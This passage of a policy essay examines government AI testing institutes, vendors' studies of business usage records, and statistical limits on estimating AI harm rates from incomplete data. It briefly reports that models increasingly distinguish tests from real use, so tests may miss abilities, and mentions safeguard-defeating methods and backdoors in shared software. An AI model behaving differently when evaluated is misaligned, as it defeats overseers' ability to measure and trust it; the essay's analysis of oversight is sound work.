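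A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico that the request was justified because the developers were American companies. The official added that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, unless the policy was for the United States to test models before Britain.

ITPro quotes an AISI spokesperson who neither confirmed nor denied the request. The spokesperson said that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could deal with these risks alone.

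The restriction seems to have been short. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn its request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, and ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

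A short delay can matter when testing takes place just before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before it goes on sale. If the US government uses all 30 days of its exclusive access, AISI has ten days left. If the developer also brings the release forward by ten days, AISI would have none. AISI tells developers about the faults it finds so that they can correct them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It could still test the model after release, but customers would already be using it.

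A second institute may also find faults that the first one missed. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI could have reported faults privately. AISI also has far more staff and money. The Associated Press puts CAISI's yearly allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

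Frazier expected governments to be reluctant to give an international body their own data and expertise. In this case, if Politico's sources are right, a government asked private companies to withhold their products from a close ally. Agreements with every leading developer would therefore not be enough for an international research body if the developers' governments objected.

### What national institutes could share

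Governments have good reasons to withhold some of this material. If a testing institute published a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, criminals could use it immediately. If a government published a list of companies with early access to a model that can break into computer networks, a foreign intelligence service would know where to try to steal the model. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train their models on the answers.

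*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks in joint safety research. The research may make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It may reveal sensitive information, for example when researchers test what a model knows about biological or nuclear weapons. It may also give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, such as by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software.

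The paper concludes that research on verification (ways to check whether others are keeping an agreement) and on shared protocols may suit cooperation even between rivals. It cites a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from avoiding an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

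Bucknall and colleagues assess areas of research rather than particular documents. The same risks suggest a rough way to divide the material that a national institute holds.

| Material | Main danger in sharing it | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| General testing software and reporting formats | Small | Share publicly |
| Rules for selecting models and testers | Small, if they omit the exact thresholds | Share publicly |
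| A model's overall test results | May show attackers which model to use | Decide case by case, and share with allied institutes first |
| A working method for defeating safeguards | Attackers could copy it | Tell the developer at once, and publish a summary after the repair |
| Test questions about weapons | Could reveal dangerous knowledge | Withhold, except from cleared partners |
| Prompts and outputs from a defence ministry's agent | Reveal operations and abilities | Withhold, but consider describing the type of failure |

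The ministry whose agent mistook a bus for a missile launcher could report that the model often confuses large vehicles in low-resolution images. The vendor and other users could act on that without knowing where the bus was. A rival with the same model would also learn of the fault, but the ministry might accept this if the rival's mistakes could start a war.

By this division, the American restrictions look too broad. Secrecy is easier to defend for the classified tests and the partners' names than for the rules on how a company joins a programme, or for every assessment that CAISI might have published. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that the public cannot judge the quality of tests it cannot see. That objection would apply even if CAISI's tests were excellent, because a company could not use a secret result to reassure its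 customers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government institute can handle sensitive findings and still publish a good deal. In June 2026, the month of CAISI's reported halt, AISI released a test in five languages of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It also released software behind its evaluations for others to use. Its public *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how capabilities and safeguards have changed across leading models released up to October 2025.

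Britain may find this easier because it has no major AI developer of its own, so reports of faults mostly concern foreign companies. But it also withholds some information. In January 2026, Narayan would not tell Parliament which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, replying that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI also depends on developers giving it access voluntarily, so it has a reason not to publish anything that would make them withdraw.

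## What vendors' studies of usage records include and leave out

Vendors study business users' records, which independent researchers can seldom see. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each published such studies in 2026. Their software sorted prompts and answers into categories, such as writing or data analysis, and their researchers worked with the totals. The results show fairly well what office workers use AI for but include little about how often the AI fails.

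OpenAI's main earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), covered consumer accounts and left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the product that organisations buy and administer for their staff. It still captured some work, because people also use their own accounts for their jobs. The sample could have included, for example, a loan officer who pasted a client's financial records into a personal account. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier study's finding that 27% of ChatGPT use was for work.

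### ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI's *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, August 2026) examined organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. For each organisation, it counted the messages employees sent, the active users and the tokens (short pieces of text) the models generated each week. It then used smaller samples to study who was using the product and for what.

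The sample for studying workers has 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. To qualify, an organisation needed a known industry, job titles for at least some of its users, and an active workspace 26 weeks after it adopted the product. An OpenAI model sorted the job titles by occupation and seniority.

The task sample is a subset of 973 organisations and 8.7 million messages. Another classifier assigned each message to one of 60 categories, such as "data analysis" or "financial and tax" advice. OpenAI has that classifier's labels only from October 30, 2025, and the study ends in March 2026. Since the researchers looked at each organisation 26 weeks after adoption, the task sample must consist of organisations that adopted the product between about May and September 2025, which leaves out the earliest customers.

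Both samples also leave out organisations that gave up on the product within six months. If a bank had cancelled after two months because ChatGPT kept misreading accounts, its messages would not be among the 17.4 million.

The findings mostly concern growth and who uses the product. Output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among organisations that had already adopted the product by the start of that period. Among American public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for other companies. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. More than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing in a given week. Financial and tax tasks were much more common in finance and insurance than elsewhere.

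No researcher manually reviewed individual customers' messages for the study. The researchers used de-identified data and reported only aggregate results. An unusual job title could identify a customer, so they withheld any title that appeared at only one organisation, unless OpenAI's own staff used it.

Three of the five authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI paid the other two, David Holtz of Columbia Business School and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School, as contractors for this work, so they were not independent researchers. They presented the work at a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research, where other economists could question the methods but not check the records.

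### What OpenAI kept back about itself

To compare adopters with other companies, Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to a database of American public companies. They then drew a random sample of the matched accounts, which gave them usage data for 417 companies. They say they sampled to limit disclosure of commercially sensitive information about OpenAI's enterprise business.

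The sampling therefore protected OpenAI's secrets rather than its customers'. A complete list of matches would have shown how many public companies were paying for the product, which a competitor or an investor would like to know. Frazier expected commercial users to hold back certain records, and here the vendor similarly held back information about its own sales.

A random sample is a sensible way to conceal the total. It doesn't favour satisfied customers or successful companies, so the averages remain usable. If OpenAI had chosen the 417 companies by hand, the data would have been much less useful for research.

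Chatterji and colleagues do not mention zero data retention. Their study leaves out the API, so it would not cover a loan agent running under zero data retention. They also do not explain how they handled Enterprise messages that customers had deleted, or whether customers could opt out of the research.

Deletion could affect the task results more than the growth figures. OpenAI can count tokens without storing any text, but its classifier has to process a message before it is deleted. If the most cautious customers delete their messages soonest, the 8.7 million classified messages may under-represent them.

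Leaving out the API also excludes most of the software that businesses build for themselves. ChatGPT and similar tools, rather than agents, generated the overwhelming majority of the output in the study. A separate OpenAI paper from June 2026, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines how use of Codex, the company's coding agent, varies between organisations and types of worker. It shares several authors with the Enterprise study.

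### Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works with programs such as Word and Outlook and can draw on a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts. More than a million companies use it. In May 2026, Counts and colleagues, all at Microsoft, published a study of its chat function. Between 82% and 89% of chat use is for work, so it gives a clearer view of office work than consumer ChatGPT does.

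Of the roughly 5.5 million sessions in the study's headline figure, about 5.3 million date from June to September 2025, and Microsoft used them only to track how the mix of requests changed over time. The main results come from 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026 and 105,000 conversations from roughly the same days, so the samples are large but cover only a single week.

To compare industries, Microsoft took about 17,500 conversations each from banking, manufacturing and consulting. They came from 5 to 11 companies per industry, chosen because their employees used Copilot heavily and steadily. The banks among them had presumably found the tool useful, and banks that tried it and lost interest would not have qualified.

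Microsoft used eyes-off analysis, in which software classifies the records and people see only aggregate figures. The raw conversations stayed in a computing environment where nobody could open them for review. Aggregate figures could leave that environment only after passing Microsoft's privacy and compliance checks, and every published figure had to draw on at least five users from five customer organisations.

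That minimum could significantly limit the industry comparison. If the banking sample contained only five banks, Microsoft could publish a figure only if users at all five had contributed to it. It would have to omit a fault that appeared at only four banks, however often it occurred there.

Microsoft excluded educational institutions from its study, along with all data subject to its EU Data Boundary, under which it keeps European customers' data within the region. The second exclusion probably removed many European businesses. The study also omits Copilot use directly in a document or an inbox, such as summarising an email thread in Outlook, but includes people who use the chat function free of charge.

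Looking for information and refining text made up almost 60% of prompts. Microsoft also classified conversations using a US Labor Department list of 332 work activities, and dropped any activity below 0.05% of the total because the software might have detected it by mistake. In a sample of 105,000, the cut-off is about 50 conversations. This precaution is reasonable for describing typical use but would be a poor rule for finding rare accidents.

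Banking employees do 238 of the listed activities, and 140 of those, including negotiating contracts, were absent from the Copilot data. Checking the quality or accuracy of data appeared, but much less often than its share of banking work would suggest. Counts and colleagues interpret such gaps as areas where AI use may grow, and suggest that specialised agents could help with data checking.

A risk researcher would first want to know how often Copilot was right when bank staff asked it to check something. Microsoft's software collected a little evidence on this by rating whether Copilot had completed each activity fully, partly or not at all. But the results combine those ratings with how common the activity was and how much of it the AI could cover, producing a single "AI applicability score". A low score could therefore mean that Copilot did the work badly or that people rarely asked for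 it.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. According to Anthropic (2026), records from Claude.ai, its chat site, show use by consumers, while records from its API show mostly use by businesses. The API figures cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so the index leaves out requests from, for example, a bank that buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service.

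Vendors' studies first included API use in September 2025. Anthropic (2025) classified 77% of it as automated, meaning the user handed over a task with little further involvement, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. This matters for the loan agent because an officer who never sees an intermediate step cannot correct it.

For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, and treated API customers as business users. Fixing software errors accounted for one in ten API records. Office and administrative work, which includes processing documents and managing email, had risen to 13%.

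One of the questions was whether Claude had succeeded at the task. It generally had, but its success rate was lower on tasks that would take a person longer. This is the closest any of the vendors' studies comes to publishing a failure rate.

Its main weakness is that Claude judged its own work from the transcript alone. If the loan agent misread a payslip and then wrote a clear memo, the conversation would look like a success unless a user pointed out the mistake.

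The June edition (Anthropic, 2026), the latest in the series, samples conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each used a seven-day sample. The data separate API use from "Claude conversations", which combine ordinary chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out with less supervision.

Most of the detailed new results concern those Claude conversations. For example, 93% of them produced an output the classifier could identify, such as an explanation or a spreadsheet formula, and documents and reports made up 20% of the output from work conversations. The equivalent breakdown for the API is in an appendix. Businesses' automated systems thus receive less attention than people typing into a chat window. Personal use accounts for about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and almost half at weekends.

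The June edition also links usage records to a survey. Anthropic matched about 9,700 people's answers with up to 20 of their sessions each, and excluded anyone with fewer than five. The sample is far from typical of the workforce, since roughly 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women. Around 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year.

The survey covers opinions about pay, skills and job security, but the same method could cover mistakes. Anthropic could ask users whether an answer had led to a loss or a complaint, and compare the replies across kinds of task. Users would forget some errors and never notice others, but the result would not depend on Claude's judgement of itself.

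A newer study, released on November 5, examined scientists' use of Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions, apparently from consumer plans, and found that data analysis accounted for about a third of them. Such a sample would omit use through a pharmaceutical company's own systems, even if its scientists used Claude every day.

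### Comparing the studies

The table compares the studies that include business users.

| Study | Records | Sample | Left out | Who could read individual records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT Enterprise | Workers: 1,764 organisations, 17.4 million messages. Tasks: 973 organisations, 8.7 million messages | The API, personal accounts and other plans; organisations no longer active after 26 weeks | No researcher reviewed messages manually; software classified them |
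| Counts and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | About 5.5 million sessions, mostly from summer 2025 | Education, EU Data Boundary data, and work done directly in documents and inboxes | Nobody; only approved totals left the system |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Claude.ai and the direct API | Transcripts from November 2025 | Requests through other companies' clouds | Claude answered questions about anonymised transcripts |
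| Anthropic, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and the direct API | Daily samples, plus about 9,700 survey respondents | Requests through other companies' clouds; the survey also omits the API | Software classified conversations and produced totals |

Most of these studies would probably leave out the bank's loan agent. The agent is software that sends requests automatically, so neither the ChatGPT Enterprise study nor the Copilot Chat study would cover it. Anthropic's API figures could include it if the bank bought access directly, but only as a tiny part of a category such as document processing. The figures wouldn't show that the documents were loan applications.

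The studies are more likely to include the loan officer. She might ask Copilot Chat to soften the wording of a refusal letter, and Microsoft's software would classify this as refining text but would not record whether the bank should have refused the loan.

Each vendor also sees only the use of its own products. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that companies they count as non-adopters may use another vendor's models, or use ChatGPT outside an Enterprise workspace. A bank that drafts letters in Copilot, writes software with Claude and runs its agent on an OpenAI model would appear in three vendors' records, each showing only part of its use, and nobody outside the bank could combine them.

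### Harms and failures

None of these studies reports how many people a business's AI system harmed, or how often a business user acted on a wrong answer. Chatterji and colleagues say that their task results do not measure the work people went on to produce. Microsoft's completion ratings and Anthropic's success rates are useful measures of whether the AI appeared to finish a task, but the result of a finished task can still be wrong.

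Commercial interests may influence what vendors choose to study. Growth in use is good news for a company selling AI, and Counts and colleagues write at length about the "next frontier" for adoption. Like Milgrom's salesman, a vendor can pick the favourable facts. If it published its business customers' error rate, competitors could use the figure in their sales pitches.

A more innocent explanation is that economists designed much of this research, and that software can recognise a request for a budget more easily than it can tell whether the budget is correct, since the correct answer is often not in the conversation. The vendors have also published some unflattering results, such as Claude's lower success rate on longer tasks. The papers alone do not show which explanation matters more.

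Vendors can already find some failures in business records. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced reports for Claude Enterprise customers that show managers what their teams produced, what it cost and where workflows failed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic launches reports to track companies’ AI spending*. Claude produces the reports by analysing a sample of the customer's transcripts, according to the Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua, which gives a missing connection to another program and an error in a tool call as examples of failures.

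These are technical faults that leave a visible trace, so the reports would probably leave out a misread payslip that nobody noticed. But a researcher could learn from them how often agents fail to reach the data they need, and for which kinds of work. The customer's own managers now receive the reports. A researcher could ask a company for its copy, which would be much less sensitive than the transcripts. Anthropic could also publish totals across many customers, as it already does for the tasks they perform.

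### Records that are analysed but not open

The vendors already held the records they studied, so they could count a business's messages without the business agreeing to work with a researcher. For example, a bank that refused to share its prompts with academics might still contribute to a vendor's chart about finance workers. In the situation Frazier described, by contrast, the user decides what to show a research facility.

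But the vendor decides which questions to study. An independent researcher who wanted to know how many of the 8.7 million categorized messages contained a serious error would have to persuade OpenAI to look. Microsoft also decides which totals may leave its eyes-off system. Chatterji and colleagues do not state whether OpenAI had to approve their findings before publication.

Anthropic is more open than the other two with its results. It releases its code and data from the Economic Index, the latter under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, according to the dataset's notes (Anthropic, 2025). An outside economist can recalculate the shares, combine them with employment statistics and dispute the conclusions. However, PPC Land reports that the system classifies conversations in aggregate without showing analysts individual transcripts. Someone who suspected that Claude had labelled failed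 tasks as successes could not check by reading a sample of the conversations.

Replication would require that check. Repeating the calculations on Anthropic's published totals would catch mistakes in the statistics but not in the labels. For the OpenAI and Microsoft studies, an outside team would need access to the companies' records even to repeat the main counts.

Outsiders can examine parts of the methods. OpenAI published the labels and definitions from the prompt for its job-title classifier, but not the whole prompt. It also published the categories for its task classifier and reported testing that classifier on conversations labelled by people and models, but gave no accuracy figure. Microsoft used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to refine its classifier of users' requests. Those conversations may not resemble exchanges about a company's own files. For work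 activities, Microsoft followed a procedure that its researchers had earlier compared with human ratings and users' feedback.

Comparing vendors provides a different, limited check. Writing is the most common work use of both Copilot and ChatGPT, so that result is less likely to come from one company's classifier. Finer differences are harder to trust. Counts and colleagues found that technical help made up 14% of Copilot use and 10% of work use on ChatGPT, but they had to match their categories to OpenAI's by hand. They also compared prompts from February 2026 with figures OpenAI had published in September 2025, so some of the difference could be due to changes over time.

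A business could have the labels tested without involving the vendor. A bank, for example, could use software to sort its stored conversations into similar categories, then have an independent researcher read a random sample of a few hundred under a confidentiality agreement. The researcher could report how often the software chose the wrong category, and how often it counted a task as complete when a loan officer later had to correct the result.

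## What independent researchers can infer from incomplete records

Researchers outside the AI companies work mainly with incident reports, totals published by the companies, a few public collections of conversations and their own tests of the models. These sources can prove that an AI system sometimes causes a particular harm. They are much weaker evidence of how often it does, because measuring that also requires records that companies and governments do not release.

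### What researchers publish about AI in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability, with the help of an OpenAI model.

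They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. About 6% of the universities' papers on generative AI matched, as did about 4% of the companies'. Finance accounted for only 36 university papers and 9 company papers in just over five years, with each paper split between its authors' institutions. Two AI models also estimated that 15% to 35% of the research on testing dealt substantively with systems in use, although they could not classify many of the papers.

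Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and outsiders' lack of data. Detailed logs might expose bias or leaks of private information, so a company has reasons not to publish what it finds in them. But the companies already have the logs, and a smaller share of their papers than of the universities' papers covered these areas. Giving academics access would therefore remove one obstacle, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone did the research.

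The percentages measure how often certain topics appear in papers, which is only loosely related to how much anyone knows about harm. A paper on predicting share prices would match the word "financial", and the classifier labelled 18% of the finance papers as safety research. The count could miss a paper on wrongly refused mortgages if its abstract used neither "finance" nor "financial". The sample also leaves out most universities, the non-profit evaluators and government institutes such as AISI, and it ends before vendors began to publish studies of business use.

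### Scores for usage and impact

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual index, scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 41 out of 100. On the five questions about usage data, such as how much people use the model and in which countries, the average was 25%. On the seven about impact, such as the split between consumers and businesses and the largest government contracts, it was 29%.

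The scores for usage data ranged from 100% for Writer, which sells AI to businesses, to zero for Google and Meta. IBM scored 80% and OpenAI 20%. A high score doesn't mean that researchers can see much of this data, because a developer also earns a point for saying that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it. IBM and Writer both said that the businesses deploying their models don't give them key information about how much people use the models or for what.

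No developer published detailed statistics on the total use of its main model. Without a total, a researcher who obtains a million records cannot tell whether they cover most of the model's use or a tiny part of it.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell to 41, from 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The drop in cooperation is clearer. According to the index, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. One company declined, saying that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

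Outsiders had even less information in 2024. For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) interviewed researchers, mostly in March and April of that year, about their access to six developers' models. They concluded that developers shared no information about usage trends, a finding that the vendors' studies have since made out of date. They also found that developers controlled the access programmes and could favour projects that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

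Public information on how people use AI is better than public information on the harm it causes. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents and websites on 13 providers. It found more public information than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but could not establish how common harms and serious incidents were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap. Criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these crimes are.

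### Public conversations and who is missing from them

Researchers who want to read actual conversations often use WildChat. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website in exchange for permission to publish users' messages and the model's answers. *WildChat* (2024) describes the first release, which has about a million conversations, along with the time, the user's country and a coded version of the user's IP address.

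Outsiders can check a classifier's labels against the full text of WildChat conversations, which they cannot do with the vendors' studies. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 WildChat conversations to study how AI systems fail. Those conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to the agents that banks now use.

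Businesses are probably almost absent from WildChat, a collection of volunteers' chats, because a bank would not run its loan agent through a website that publishes everything it receives. Some people did use the site for their jobs, and a loan officer could have asked it to improve a letter. But the collection is very unlikely to contain a bank's standing instructions, its agent's queries to a credit bureau or the memo that an officer corrected.

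WildChat's users are not typical either. They needed no account and did not face the usual usage limits. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned and people who wanted to test the model with explicit or prohibited requests. It also cites research showing that heavy users account for a larger share of the conversations in WildChat than in a random sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. *Trust No Bot* (2024) likewise warns that people may have preferred WildChat for sensitive or disallowed tasks. It compares WildChat with ShareGPT, which collects conversations that users chose to share and so would leave out anything they preferred to keep private.

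Researchers may remove still more business use when they clean the data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows individual users over time, drops 677,000 conversations from a later version of WildChat because they probably came from shared networks. It excludes any internet address with more than 161 conversations. This limit is sensible for a study of individuals, but an office whose staff share one connection could easily exceed it. The study used WildChat to repeat an analysis of Bing Copilot records that could not be released, so outsiders can check only the WildChat analysis.

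WildChat is still useful. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) treats its comparisons as descriptions of the dataset rather than estimates for whole countries, which is reasonable. Problems arise when someone applies a failure rate from WildChat to banks.

### How wide the range can be

Suppose a researcher can see a share *s* of all the tasks that AI agents carry out for banks, and finds that a share *r* of the visible tasks harmed somebody. The harm rate among the hidden tasks, *h*, is unknown. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by the amount of use in each group:

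overall rate = *rs* + *h*(1 − *s*).

Since *h* could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate must lie between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *s*). Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives this range for any event when some outcomes are missing.

Suppose *s* = 60% and *r* = 0.1%. (The harm rates and shares in these examples are invented.) Out of a million tasks, the researcher sees 600,000 and finds 600 that caused harm. The other 400,000 could all be harmless or all be harmful, so the total number of harmful tasks is between 600 and 400,600, and the overall rate is between 0.06% and 40.06%.

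Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width is the hidden share, 1 − *s*, whether the researcher reads every visible record or a good sample of them. For example, the 17.4 million messages in OpenAI's study of organisations contain no information about customers outside the sample.

It is implausible that every hidden task harmed someone, but ruling that out requires an assumption about the hidden tasks. If they are at most ten times as risky as the visible ones, *h* is at most 1%, and the upper limit falls to 0.46%. The table shows how much the upper limit depends on this assumption.

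| Assumption about hidden tasks | Highest possible *h* | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.06% to 40.06% |
| At most 100 times as risky as visible tasks | 10% | 0.06% to 4.06% |
| At most ten times as risky | 1% | 0.06% to 0.46% |
| No riskier | 0.1% | 0.06% to 0.10% |
| Exactly as risky | 0.1% | 0.10% |

Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The last row gives a single figure only because the researcher has assumed that the hidden banks are just like the others. The visible records cannot disprove any of these assumptions, because they contain no information about *h*. Evidence for the assumptions has to come from other sources, such as compensation claims or a bank supervisor's inspection.

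### Where a believable assumption might come from

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, health officials had the same problem with people who had not been tested. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) examines what could be inferred from the available tests. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population. Without an assumption about untested people, the possible infection rates would have spanned more than 99 percentage points.

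But officials mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been close to an infected person. Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This narrowed the range for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%. That was still very wide, but the method also gave a useful upper limit for Italy, where the death rate among all infected people was at most 8.6%, compared with 12.5% among confirmed cases.

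Their assumption was believable because everyone knew the rules for who got a test. A researcher studying banks has no such rule for which banks share their records. In the earlier model of disclosure, a refusal indicated a weak agent only if somebody rewarded good records. The researcher would need to know why some banks refused before assuming that the agents at those banks were no riskier than the rest.

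The Covid study also allowed for tests that missed infections, assuming that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. Software that searches loan files for harm will miss some cases too, such as a wrongly refused applicant who never complained. Suppose that in the bank example, 1% of the tasks the software passes as harmless did hurt someone. The true rate of harm for visible tasks is then about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If hidden tasks could still be ten times as risky, the upper limit for all tasks rises from 0.46% to about 5.1%, so a small weakness in the checking can matter more than a large number of hidden records.

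The researcher may not know *s*, the visible share, either, because developers do not publish their total use. If *s* could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, the range under the ten-times assumption widens from 0.06%–0.46% to 0.03%–0.73%.

### When the records are a biased sample

The simplest mistake is to report *r*, the rate among the visible records, as the overall rate. This causes selection bias because the visible records differ systematically from the hidden ones.

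Suppose banks use AI for 100,000 tasks. Most are drafting letters, which rarely hurts anyone, and the rest are making recommendations on loans, where mistakes are more common. The banks willingly disclose the letters but release only a tenth of the loan recommendations.

| | Letters | Loan recommendations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful tasks | 35 | 600 | 635 |
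| Disclosed tasks | 56,000 | 3,000 | 59,000 |
| Harmful tasks among those disclosed | 28 | 60 | 88 |

The harm rate in the disclosed records is 0.15% (88 out of 59,000), but the true rate is 0.64%, more than four times as high. No bank has falsified anything, and the disclosed records give the correct harm rate for each type of work, 0.05% for letters and 2% for loan recommendations.

A researcher can correct this error if she knows how much of each type of work the banks do. She can then weight the loan recommendations at 30% and get the true overall rate. Vendors' totals would be valuable for this, even though they contain no failure rates, because they can show how the mix of work in the visible records differs from the mix in ordinary use.

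The correction fails if banks also consider the outcome when deciding what to release. Suppose they disclose 10% of the harmless loan recommendations but only 2% of the harmful ones, perhaps because their lawyers hold back any file with a complaint. The researcher sees 2,940 harmless recommendations and 12 harmful ones, a rate of 0.41% rather than 2%. After the same correction, she would estimate an overall rate of 0.16%, about a quarter of the true figure.

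The disclosed files would look the same to her in either case except for the lower rate, and she could not know that the rate should have been higher. The correction assumes that the data are missing at random, meaning that among tasks of the same type, whether a record is visible is unrelated to whether the task caused harm. Manski notes that the data cannot refute this assumption.

Selection can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. A database of incidents contains only things that went wrong, and prohibited requests may make up a larger share of WildChat than of office use. A misuse rate calculated from WildChat could therefore overstate misuse by a bank's staff, and researchers could learn almost nothing from the same conversations about AI misreading payslips.

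### What it means to find no harm

A vendor or a bank might report that it checked 30,000 records and found no harm. That is good news, but the true rate may not be zero, because a rare harm can easily be absent from a sample.

If the true rate is *p* and the records are independent, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper limit, a statistician finds the rate at which that chance is 5%:

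(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If a sample of 30,000 records contains no cases of harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, by the rule of three. If harm were more common than that, a sample of this size would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time.

The limit applies only to the population the researcher sampled. If she drew her 30,000 records at random from the 60% of all banks' tasks that she could see, the other 40% could still have any harm rate. Even if she assumes that the harm rate in that 40%, *h*, is at most ten times the limit for visible tasks, the limit for all tasks is about 1 in 2,200.

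The records must also be independent of each other, which is a strong assumption for software. Suppose the 30,000 files come from 30 banks, with 1,000 from each, and the harm results from a mistake in how a bank set up its agent. Most files from a bank with the mistake would show the harm, and none from the other banks would. The researcher has in effect examined 30 setups rather than 30,000 separate events. If no file shows the harm, up to about 10% of banks could still have made the mistake.

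Finally, someone must be able to recognise the harm. Because borrowers default late, a check in the first month could find no bad loans among 30,000 even if the agent had recommended hundreds of bad ones.

### Questions that do not need the hidden records

A single verified case proves that an agent can misread a payslip and recommend refusing a good applicant. A researcher who can use the same model does not need a bank's help, because she can invent the payslips herself. Testers also write their own prompts to find out whether a model can break into a computer network.

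Outsiders can test a model for bias, harmful content and differences in performance with their own prompts, which helps to explain why they have studied these subjects well. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that academics, non-profits and other third parties covered all three more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Outsiders cannot use the same method to establish facts such as where the training data came from, which only the developer can report with authority.

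Failing to find a dangerous ability in a model is weaker evidence than finding one. The testers may not have tried the right prompt, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss an ability the model has.

Researchers can also use visible records to answer some questions about scale, because hidden records can only add to the number of people harmed. In the example with a million tasks, at least 600 caused harm, a rate of at least 0.06%. If a regulator had decided to act whenever the overall rate exceeded 0.05%, it would have enough evidence to act, and a bank could not reasonably ask it to wait for complete data.

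With a threshold of 1%, the regulator would have to judge whether the hidden tasks are more than 23.5 times as risky as the visible ones, since only then would the overall rate exceed 1%. The bank and its critics could then argue about whether that is plausible, which is more productive than arguing about whether the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

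### Questions that do need them

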